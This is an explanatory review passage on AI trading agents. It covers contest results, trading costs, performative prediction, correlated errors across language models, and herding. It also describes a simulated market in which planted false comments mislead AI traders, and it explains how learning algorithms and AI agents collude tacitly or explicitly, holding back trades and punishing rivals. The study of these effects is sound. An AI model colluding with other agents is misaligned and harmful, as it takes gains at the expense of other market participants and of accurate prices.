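The prompts were identical, so differences in instructions cannot explain the ranking, but luck can. A strategy's average return divided by its sampling error is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio had a very high Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before trading costs. Over two weeks, its expected return would be only 0.6 times the sampling error. The portfolio would need more than five months to reach twice the sampling error, a common standard of evidence, and a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need four years. Most contests end long before that. ThinkAdvisor suggests that the contests are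 short because the models mostly lose money.

Later contests used other markets. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes Alpha Arena's season 1.5, in which eight models traded American shares from November 20 to December 3, 2025, again with $10,000 each. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a test of language models as independent currency traders.

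Agent Market Arena, a benchmark from 2025, runs continuously instead of for a fixed season. It covers shares and cryptocurrency, and people check the news that the agents receive. It separates the model from the *framework*, the software that decides how the agent uses memory and handles risk. Its developers combined four frameworks with five models and found that the framework affected results more than the model did. Two people who use the same model in different frameworks may therefore not be running close copies of the same agent.

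The agents in these contests share a market, so they could affect one another. But each contest runs only one or a few copies of each agent, and they have too little money to move prices noticeably.

### More money and more users

A live contest includes the agent's own price impact, but the account is so small that the impact hardly matters. In the earlier example of a share with 2 percent daily volatility and $100 million of daily trading, a $10,000 order would move the price by about 2 basis points under the square-root law, while a $10 million order would move it by about 63.

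Trading costs can quickly use up a profit, as Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio shows. It earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs, or about 700 percent over the whole period. When buying and later selling a share cost 5 basis points, the total return was above 300 percent. At 10 basis points it was above 100 percent, and at 20 the strategy lost money.

Costs matter so much because the portfolio replaced nearly all its positions every day. For each dollar held in shares with good news and another sold short, it would have paid the round-trip trading cost about 1.9 times a day. Its daily profit of 34 basis points before costs therefore disappears when the round-trip cost reaches about 18 basis points (34 divided by 1.9). Making only a quarter of the usual changes each day helped only a little, raising the Sharpe ratio at a cost of 10 basis points from 1.29 to 1.34.

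The square-root law can convert this limit on cost into a limit on order size. If buying and selling cost the same, each can cost at most 9 basis points. For a share with a volatility of 2 percent, the average cost reaches that level when the order is about 0.45 percent of the day's trading. For a large company with $100 million of daily trading, the combined limit for all the model's users is about $450,000. For a small company with $5 million, it is about $22,500, so two accounts buying $10,000 each would make money, but three would lose money.

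These limits are rough because they apply the portfolio's average profit to every share. When GPT-4's answer changed from neutral to positive, the predicted next-day return rose by 0.49 percentage points for small companies and 0.09 points for others. This larger effect would raise the limit for small companies, but their prices also tend to swing more, which would lower it.

Other users can also take the profit before the agent's order reaches the market. The portfolio bought at the opening price, after overnight news. If many people used the same model to read the same headlines, they would all try to buy at the opening, which would push the opening price up toward the closing price the model expected. The forecast could be just as accurate, but everyone who bought would gain less.

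A backtest that charges a fixed cost per trade leaves out both effects. The correct cost depends on how many copies are trading, which the developer does not know when running the test. It may also depend on the test's result, because a better published score attracts more users.

### How trades change the next model's data

Trading can also change what later models learn. Suppose that after a certain kind of good news, a share's price usually rises by 100 basis points over the following month. The process then has four steps:

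1. A developer trains a model on past prices, and it learns to expect a gain of 100 basis points.
2. The model's users buy as soon as such news appears. Their orders immediately raise the price by 40 basis points, leaving 60 for the rest of the month.
3. The market's records now show a gain of 60 basis points after this kind of news.
4. The developer trains the next model on these records, and it learns to expect 60.

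The second model is correct about the current market, but its estimate does not show how large the pattern would be if the first model's users stopped trading.

Later estimates depend on how those users respond. If trading always removed 40 percent of the gain that the latest model predicts, a prediction of 60 basis points would lead users to remove only 24, and the third model would find 76. The next two would find about 70 and 72, and the estimates would settle near 71. But if trading removed more than 100 percent of the predicted gain, each new estimate would overshoot by more than the last.

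This is an example of performative prediction, as is forecasting students' success from the number of books at home. Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea in 2020 and studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the data its use has produced. Under some conditions, this retraining reaches a *performatively stable* model, one that best fits the data its own use produces. In the trading example, that model predicts a gain of 71 basis points.

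A stable model would do well on new data because its training and test data both include the effects of its users' trades. Testing on new data can therefore detect overfitting without showing how much of the pattern those trades have removed.

Trivedi and colleagues call the wider problem the *train-test-deploy gap*. They define it as the difference between an agent's performance on historical data, which it could not affect, and its performance on data that include other participants' responses to it. The gap can appear without any retraining, for example if traders stop making the offers the agent exploits, an exchange changes its rules, or rival algorithms adapt.

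The paper also calls this kind of optimization "self-undermining": the harder an agent exploits a past pattern, the more reason others have to change the behavior that created it. It argues that the gap should stay small for weak agents and grow as agents become more capable. This argument is theoretical, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much of a backtested return will remain.

### Meng and Chen's half-life

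Meng and Chen offer a formula that does give a number. It estimates a signal's half-life, the time it takes for its excess return to fall by half:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI (not the θ in the Grossman-Stiglitz model), and δ (delta) is the extra rate that AI traders add. The extra rate increases with the number of AI traders, the similarity of their forecasts and how aggressively they trade.

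Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a signal that AI traders don't use has a half-life of 0.693 / 0.012, or about 58 months. Meng and Chen put the current half-life at 18 months, which requires θ and δ to add up to 0.693 / 18, or about 0.0385. δ must therefore be about 0.027.

The same rates determine how much of the pattern a newly trained model would find:

measured effect = original effect × θ / (θ + δ)

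With these values, the new model estimates the effect at about 31 percent of its original size. If a signal once predicted a gain of 100 basis points, the new model would predict about 31. As long as AI traders keep trading just as heavily, every later model will also estimate about 31 percent of the original, so the loss does not compound with each retraining.

In the full model, the original pattern can also shrink or recover. Heavy trading erodes it, while new mispricings restore it, for example when inexperienced investors enter the market or a fund has to sell for regulatory reasons. Below a certain level of AI adoption, the pattern recovers as fast as trading erodes it. Forecasts then look accurate, so managers rely on AI more and adoption rises. When returns later fall, managers may blame a change in the market, because they can't observe what would have happened without the other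 AI traders. Meng and Chen call this the "competence illusion".

### Which entrants do the most damage

Meng and Chen correctly describe the half-life as a convex, falling function of adoption. Such a curve flattens as it falls, so each new AI trader shortens the half-life by less than the one before. But Meng and Chen interpret convexity to mean that each new trader shortens it by more.

The table shows this using their formula and assumes that δ grows in proportion to adoption. Under that assumption, the half-life falls to 18 months when 70 percent of institutions use AI.

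| Institutions using AI | Half-life | Months lost if adoption rises 10 points | Share of original effect a new model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8 months | 13.9 | 100% |
| 10% | 43.9 months | 8.5 | 76% |
| 20% | 35.4 months | 5.7 | 61% |
| 50% | 22.4 months | 2.4 | 39% |
| 70% | 18.0 months | 1.6 | 31% |

The first 10 percent of institutions to adopt AI shorten the half-life by almost 14 months, while a rise in adoption from 70 to 80 percent shortens it by less than two. In Meng and Chen's main version of the model, δ grows more than proportionally with adoption, so each entrant adds more to the rate of decay than the one before. The half-life can still fall by less each time, just as speeding up from 100 to 110 kilometers an hour saves less time on a journey than speeding up from 20 to 30.

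A developer could therefore detect much of the eventual loss by testing only a few copies. In Kyle's market too, adding a second copy reduces the profit per copy by more than half.

### What the half-life estimate rests on

Meng and Chen list the 18-month half-life as an input parameter and calculate δ from it, although their abstract presents it as something the model implies. The 31 percent figure follows from the same assumption. If the current half-life were 36 months, the formula would give 62 percent.

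Meng and Chen's empirical tests are simulations calibrated to real data. In one, the median quantitative fund's alpha falls from 3.6 to 1.0 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. But they calibrated the simulation to match a drop in half-life from about 60 months to about 18, so a large decline was to be expected. In another, institutions' portfolios become 42 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024. Neither result measures AI's effect on real funds. Meng and Chen acknowledge that nobody has yet established the causal link, and they suggest looking for it by comparing funds that rely heavily on text analysis with other funds before and after the release of new language models.

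The paper does report one trend from actual company filings. All of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI, up from about 25 percent in 2016. But a fund can mention AI without trading on its forecasts, so this trend is weak evidence of the adoption rate in the formula. The paper is also inconsistent about that rate. It uses 70 percent both for the present and for algorithmic trading in 2010, but elsewhere puts adoption before about 2012 below 20 percent.

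The estimate of θ is also flawed because it comes from McLean and Pontiff's published signals, which probably declined partly through human copying. The 58-month half-life therefore describes a market with little AI but with existing competition among human traders.

The model also uses θ for both how quickly a single mispricing disappears and how quickly a whole strategy stops working. A share can return to its correct price within days while the strategy that finds such shares remains profitable for decades. Because the formula for δ divides by price impact, it implies that equally aggressive traders remove a pattern faster in a market where their orders move prices *less*.

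Regardless of these details, any trading that moves prices toward a forecast will weaken the pattern in later data. But the formula is more useful for exploring assumptions than for predicting how long an AI agent's advantage will last.

### Returns from reading the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang used real share prices and kept the same model and prompt throughout, so they could check whether their simulated portfolio became less profitable as more people used language models. The latest version of their study, from October 2025, gives an annual Sharpe ratio for each period. The table's last column adds a rough standard error, calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

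| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The ratio fell by more than 80 percent in under three years. Language model use grew quickly during part of that time, with monthly visits to ChatGPT rising from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion at the end of 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory predicts such a decline in the ratio, because investors who use similar models push prices toward the models' forecasts sooner. They call their evidence "suggestive" and accept that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

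The timing weakens the case that copying was the main cause. More than half of the decline happened between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Very few traders could have been using the tested model during the steepest part of the fall. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research showing that asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply in 2022, so earlier models may have had some effect. Traders may also have improved older methods of analyzing news.

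The later decline fits the spread of ChatGPT better but is less certain. The drop from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in early 2024 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Over the entire period, the drop is about twice its standard error. The pattern is less clear for headlines released during the trading day, where the strategy's returns were reliably above zero in 2022 and 2023 but not in early 2024.

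The publication of the study's first version in April 2023 also complicates the comparison. If the researchers chose their method partly because it worked on the early data, luck may have inflated the early results (the overfitting problem that affects published signals). Other traders could also have copied the strategy after reading about it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people were trading on such forecasts and in which shares, which they can't tell from the number of visits to ChatGPT.

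In an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the basic version of the strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. Lopez-Lira knows the data well, but this is an opinion rather than another measurement.

The decline may be specific to strategies that anyone can copy, such as asking a chatbot about public headlines. Sheng, Sun and colleagues found that hedge funds using generative AI still earned more than other hedge funds. This is compatible with the decline because a hedge fund can combine a language model with its own data, research and trading systems.

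### Herding by people who use AI

Many investors who ask similar models for advice may buy and sell the same shares at the same time and make the same mistakes. *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, November 2026) argued that individual investors who rely on chatbots could become a new kind of noise trader. They might all apply sound methods in the same way, without noticing when those methods stopped working. Their combined orders would then push prices too far, and professional investors with a different view could profit from the error.

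In that case, adding copies of one agent would make a different agent more valuable. A fund that measured only the popular agent's falling return would miss the growing opportunity to trade against it. But Alsahli is predicting how investors may behave, so his article is weaker evidence than a record of their trades would be.

In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, also from November 2026, Klement doubts that AI-driven investing is a major share of market activity yet, so he discusses a simulation by the economist Andrew Lo and others, though he says he would normally avoid writing about simulations. His view conflicts with Meng and Chen's assumption that adoption has reached 70 percent. The two may be describing different things, because most large firms could use AI somewhere in their research while its forecasts drive only a small part of their trading.

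Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, which is the best evidence that AI users collectively affect markets. The service's users were numerous or active enough to make a measurable difference. But every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the fall in volume cannot show whether ChatGPT's users had been buying the same shares or trading with one another.

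## How alike AI agents are, and what that does to a market

Whether people who use AI buy the same shares depends partly on how often AI models reach the same conclusions. If agents' mistakes are unrelated, one agent's mistaken purchase tends to offset another's mistaken sale and the price hardly moves, but orders based on the same mistake add up. The *effective number of agents* measures how independent the agents' mistakes are. It is the number of independent agents whose average would be as noisy as the actual group's.

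### Counting correlated agents

Suppose n agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (sigma squared), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the average divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

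The average of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which it cannot exceed.

| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
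| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a million agents count as only two independent agents. Even a low correlation matters in a large group. Bucci and colleagues estimated a correlation of only 0.025 between fund managers' trades, but at that level even an unlimited number of managers would count as no more than 40 independent ones.

A million agents with an effective number of two still place a million orders, and those orders rise and fall together. If each agent's order varied independently with a standard deviation of one share, the combined order would have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.5 between orders, it would be about 707,000 shares. The profit formula for identical traders in Kyle's market depends on how many traders place orders, so n in that formula must be the actual number of agents, not the effective number.

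### How alike AI models trade

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how much of an asset they would buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the asset's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, any competent trader should buy it, so agreement about that purchase isn't worrying. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, and compared what was left.

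Among the 21 pairs that the seven models form, the more capable the two models were on general tests, the more alike their remaining trades were. Capability and shared provider together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test of capability, but sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The remaining trades of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging over any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging over about two independent models would.

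The statistics overstate how much evidence there is, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. One weak model that traded erratically would lower the correlation in all six and make capability look important. The result on providers is also weak, because few pairs come from the same company. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three such pairs.

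The measure could be too high or too low for a real market. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would make individual trades differ. The remaining trades also include sensible reactions to price movements and analysts' opinions. Two good models may agree because both read the same evidence correctly, and their agreement would still move prices.

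### When similar traders help and when they do harm

Ross and colleagues then let AI agents trade in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one AI model, and the researchers raised the proportion of AI traders in steps from zero to 100 percent.

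With sound information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the proportion of AI traders rose, for all three models tested. When every trader was an AI agent, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smallest for the model that placed the largest orders for a given gap and largest for the one that traded most cautiously. The agents beat random traders, as expected, because each received a noisy estimate of the true value.

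In another experiment, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that this estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. Suppose the estimate is $120 and the price is $100. An agent that believes the comments values the asset at only about $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy. As more AI agents took part, the price moved further from the value. With only AI traders in the market, the gap was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Only 42 to 68 percent of the agents' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were harmless and mixed.

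This shows that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it does not isolate the effect of correlation, because the comments would have misled a single agent too. A cleaner test would also give each agent different false comments, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic, and check whether the errors canceled. The noise traders also had an unusual advantage because they ignored all information, so the comments could not mislead them. Each setting ran only three times in this experiment and five times in the earlier one.

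The simulations also do not measure how an agent's value falls with adoption, because the paper does not report traders' profits. In Kyle's market, adding informed traders makes prices more accurate and reduces what each of them earns. The better tracking in the simulations is consistent with this pattern but does not confirm it. Even with profit data, the effect of adding agents would be harder to isolate, because each step replaced noise traders, from whom informed traders usually profit, with competing AI agents. To estimate v(n), researchers would have to keep the number of noise traders fixed while adding agents.

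### Shared mistakes on other tasks

Much larger samples exist outside trading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

| Collection of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
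| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found, as Ross and colleagues had, that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. But they also found that models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. With tens of thousands of pairs, they could detect an effect that Ross and colleagues would probably have missed. Changing providers may help a little, though less than expected from the number of companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, though they have no publicly known connection.

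AI models also make similar errors when they forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. At the average of 0.77, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those figures come from a different study.

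Part of the high correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict tosses of a fair coin. The best forecast is always 50 percent, but each forecaster typically strays from it by 20 points. The outcome counts as either 0 or 100, so both forecasts usually miss by a wide margin in the same direction. The correlation between their errors is 0.86, even though the forecasters stray from 50 percent independently of each other. A better sign of a shared flaw in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes," by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

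Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a finding that ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Developers had tuned the models to give answers people prefer. The figure appears to come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which ten agents started with $100 each and bet on 50 questions in turn. By the formula above, 1.4 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.68. The agents were wrong about 44 percent of the time on average, and they tended to be right or wrong together.

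### How much agreement should one expect?

Good forecasters also fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones, so some agreement would occur even without a shared flaw. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90 percent of the easy questions and 30 percent of the hard ones correctly, and within each group their mistakes are independent. Each model is right 60 percent of the time overall. If their mistakes were also independent across the full set, they would be both right or both wrong on 52 percent of questions. Instead, they are both right or both wrong on 70 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375. Ten models with that correlation would count as only 2.3 independent ones.

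Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this reasoning to the same two sources of answers that Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) They fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, then measured how much agreement it left unexplained. The unexplained agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

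That could mean the models are less alike than earlier studies suggested, but difficulty is itself estimated from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. When they added other companies' models, the same OpenAI models looked correlated, because some questions that had seemed hard turned out to be hard mainly for them. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone cannot determine which baseline is right.

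The choice of baseline matters most when someone wants to know why models agree. A developer deciding whether to combine several models, for example, needs to know whether they share a flaw that another model would avoid. The cause matters less for a stock's price. If a confusing earnings report leads a thousand agents to sell, the price falls whether the agents share a flaw or the report would have confused anyone. A study of crowding should therefore measure the correlation between agents' orders directly, without removing the part that task difficulty explains.

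### Models that trade differently

Some AI models behave very differently from one another in a market. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a laboratory market that economists had used with human participants. Six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and a higher average forecast raises the price. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05, or 60.

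With six copies of the same model in each market, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven did neither, but most of their forecasts were systematically biased. Both the weakest models and some of the strongest produced no bubbles. The weakest could not follow a trend well enough to create one, while the strong ones worked out the asset's value and kept to it.

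These differences did not cancel out when the researchers put six different models in one market. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models had produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. The agents also remained partly synchronized. The error in their average forecast accounted for 41 percent of their squared errors, and differences between agents accounted for the rest.

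The mixed markets also show why comparing models in isolation can mislead. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini look nearly identical when each trades only with its own copies, because both forecast about 60. When each joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model prone to bubbles, both started following the trend. But Gemini-3-Flash tried to anticipate the other agents' forecasts and made price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini moved more cautiously and made them smaller.

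Agents in this market earn points for accurate forecasts, not for trading profits. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 536 points per period among the Qwen agents, and GPT-5 Mini averaged 320. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash that always forecast 60 would each earn the maximum of 1,300, because their forecasts keep the price at exactly 60. Copies help one another here, and all the agents can earn the maximum at once, so the experiment is better evidence about how models behave together than about how they compete for a limited gain.

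### How different models end up making the same trade

Two funds can make the same trades with different models. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes one fund that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and another that combines several simpler models. Both read similar prices and company reports and train their systems to meet similar goals. If they buy the same shares after good news and sell them after losses, their different software does not protect either from crowding.

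Selecting outputs by the same criterion can remove most of the differences between models. Suppose two funds each generate twenty different portfolios and keep the one with the highest expected return below a fixed level of risk. The forty portfolios may vary widely, but if the funds' estimates of risk and return are similar, the two they keep will probably hold many of the same shares. Generating more portfolios could make those two even more alike, because each fund would be more likely to find the portfolio that scores best on the shared criterion.

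*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) presents a real design of this kind, in which about 50 specialized agents forecast markets, build portfolios by more than 20 competing methods, and criticize and vote on one another's work. A single investment policy statement, which sets out an investor's goals and limits, governs the whole process. Kahl argues that such a system widens the search without making its results independent, and calls the outcome "evaluative crowding." In his simulation, investors with more similar criteria held more of the same assets and suffered more of their losses at the same time. The simulation is highly simplified, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is among real funds.

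A shared source can have the same effect as a shared criterion. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents with web access predicted 104 football matches. They rarely disagreed, and their probabilities stayed close to those implied by betting odds. Gemini, which rarely cited the odds, strayed furthest from them. The odds were slightly more accurate than even the best agent, so following them was sensible. But an agent that only repeats the market's estimate has no reason to expect to profit from betting against it.

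Developers can use randomness to make agents differ in some of their mistakes but not all, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains. Some mistakes come from random choices a system makes during training, and training it again on the same data can avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data. If a kind of market crash never appears in the training data, every model trained on those data may misjudge it, however many times the developer retrains. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of missing such a pattern because the data lack it. Five models trained on separate data would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases, while five trained on the same data would all miss it 10 percent of the time.

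### Crowded shares and market-wide selling

Similar forecasts and simultaneous selling can have separate causes. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market where AI agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The shares' underlying returns come from real American stocks between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' orders move prices according to the square-root law.

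Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers the agents amount to. The average correlation between their views is

ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the part of each agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, and c is the part of the models' views that all providers share. H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, so it is 1 if one company serves everyone and close to 0 if there are many small ones. Kohli set h at 0.4 and c at 0.48. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which puts H at 0.66. The correlation is then 0.49, and the agents count as about 2.0 independent agents, however many clients they serve. Shares are more even among business customers, which raises the number to 2.7, and a perfectly diverse set of providers would raise it to 3.5.

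Kohli took the value of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' study, so this does not independently confirm their result. The answer also depends on h, which is an assumption. If clients' circumstances made no difference to the agents' views, the effective number would fall from 2.0 to 1.2.

Market-wide selling got worse as agents managed more of the market, but concentration among providers made practically no difference. Kohli measured this selling by how far agents pushed down the whole market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. The fall grew from 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market to 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Replacing today's mix of providers with ten equal ones left the fall practically unchanged.

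An agent acting on its views about shares mostly moves money from one share to another. If it prefers a chip maker to a bank, it buys the first and sells the second, so even a million identical agents would distort those two prices without selling the market as a whole. Automatic risk rules instead cut all of an agent's holdings together. Half the agents reduced all their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30 percent halved their holdings after a 15 percent loss. When prices fell sharply, many agents sold part of every holding in proportion, whatever they thought of each company. In August 2007, quantitative funds likewise cut their positions together for reasons that had little to do with the companies they owned.

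The table shows how three changes affected both kinds of harm. The risk-rule change set different thresholds for different clients, spread trades over five days, and limited agents' total daily trading when it became unusually heavy.

| Change | Market-wide selling | Price distortion in single shares |
|---|---|---|
| More evenly divided providers | −1% | +1% |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | +5% | −4% |
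| Less synchronized risk rules | −64% | −33% |

Kohli concludes that similar models crowd into individual shares and recommends a wider range of models as a remedy. The conclusion is plausible, but the simulation gives little support for the remedy. Dividing clients more evenly among providers did not measurably reduce distortion in individual shares, even when agents held stronger views. This may be because nearly half of the content of the models' views is common to all providers, so changing provider does not change that part.

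Provider diversity helped more when false information reached only one provider. The market fell by about 1.05 percent when that was the largest chatbot provider, compared with 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent regardless of how clients were divided.

The agents in this simulation follow fixed rules and are not language models. Other investors appear only through the way prices respond to orders, so the simulation leaves out buyers who might step in when forced selling makes shares cheap, which could make real falls smaller. Kohli also chose how many agents use each risk rule, and the amount of synchronized selling depends on that choice. The distinction between views and risk rules is more reliable than the percentages. Two agents can disagree about every company and still sell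 on the same day if their risk rules have the same trigger, so a test that compares only their forecasts would not reveal the danger.

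## When agents collude instead of competing the gain away

In the models so far, profit per copy falls because each copy takes as much as it can. If all the copies held back, they could keep more of the gain. Economists call this *collusion*, and the usual example is firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Learning algorithms can reach a similar result without any agreement, and AI agents that can write to one another have also explicitly agreed to collude. The value curve then falls more slowly than it would under competition, but other people pay for the difference.

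### What holding back is worth

If n informed copies in the one-round version of Kyle's market trade as if they were one trader, they share the profit that a lone trader would earn.

| Copies | Profit per copy if they compete (in units of s) | Profit per copy if they collude (in units of s) | Information in the price if they compete | Information in the price if they collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
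| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.250 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 99% | 50% |

Perfect collusion keeps the total profit from shrinking, but v(n) still falls because the copies have to divide one trader's profit. Two copies earn only 6 percent more by colluding than by competing, ten earn 74 percent more, and a hundred earn about five times as much. When trading is continuous, even two copies have a strong reason to collude, since they would earn almost nothing by competing.

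Each copy can do even better by cheating while the others hold back. The next table shows the case of two copies, with s set at $1 million. A cautious order is half of what a lone trader would buy, and an aggressive order is a third larger than a cautious one. Market makers still set prices as though there were one informed trader.

| First copy's order | Second copy's order | First copy's profit | Second copy's profit |
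|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | $278,000 | $208,000 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | $222,000 | $222,000 |

In a single round, a copy earns more by ordering aggressively, whatever the other copy does. But if the copies meet repeatedly, a copy that orders aggressively while the other holds back may not keep the extra $28,000 it gains. One later round in which both order aggressively costs it about $28,000, and a second leaves it worse off than if it had held back.

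### How an algorithm learns to hold back

*Q-learning* is a simple way for a program to learn by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation, where the situation can include what happened in the previous round. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It then updates its estimate for the action it took:

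new estimate = (1 − g) × old estimate + g × (profit this round + b × best estimate for next round)

The learning rate g determines how quickly estimates change, and b is the weight on later profits. If a price war regularly follows an aggressive move, the best estimate for the next round is low, which lowers the estimate for the aggressive move. So the program can learn to hold back without knowing that it has a rival.

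Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products and measured the result with an index:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist would. It averaged about 0.85. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had therefore learned both to charge more and to punish price cuts.

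Adding firms weakened the effect, lowering the index to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. The index does not measure how much money is at stake. For two copies in the one-round Kyle market, an index of 85 percent would raise each copy's profit only from 0.236 to 0.248.

### AI traders that hold back

Traders find it harder to collude than shops do, because they cannot see what their rivals are doing. Suppose a share is underpriced by $1 in the two-copy example. If one copy switches to an aggressive order, the price rises by an extra 8 cents. But noise traders' orders move the price up or down by about 50 cents in a typical round, so the other copy can hardly detect the switch.

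Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether algorithms could collude anyway. They first worked out when informed traders could collude in theory, using a generalized version of Kyle's market in which the same traders meet repeatedly. They then replaced those traders with Q-learning programs. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent, and prices became less accurate. Dou and colleagues traced the result to two mechanisms.

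The first is a *price-trigger strategy*. Each program trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would normally explain, then trades aggressively for a while. The aggressive trading punishes cheating, but a burst of noise trading can also trigger it. The strategy works only if there is little noise trading and prices respond weakly to information. In Kyle's original market, less noise alone would not help, because market makers would respond more strongly to each order, and noise would move the price as much as before. Dou and colleagues' market also contains investors who ignore what the price reveals. If those investors influence the price enough, the programs can distinguish a rival's order from noise.

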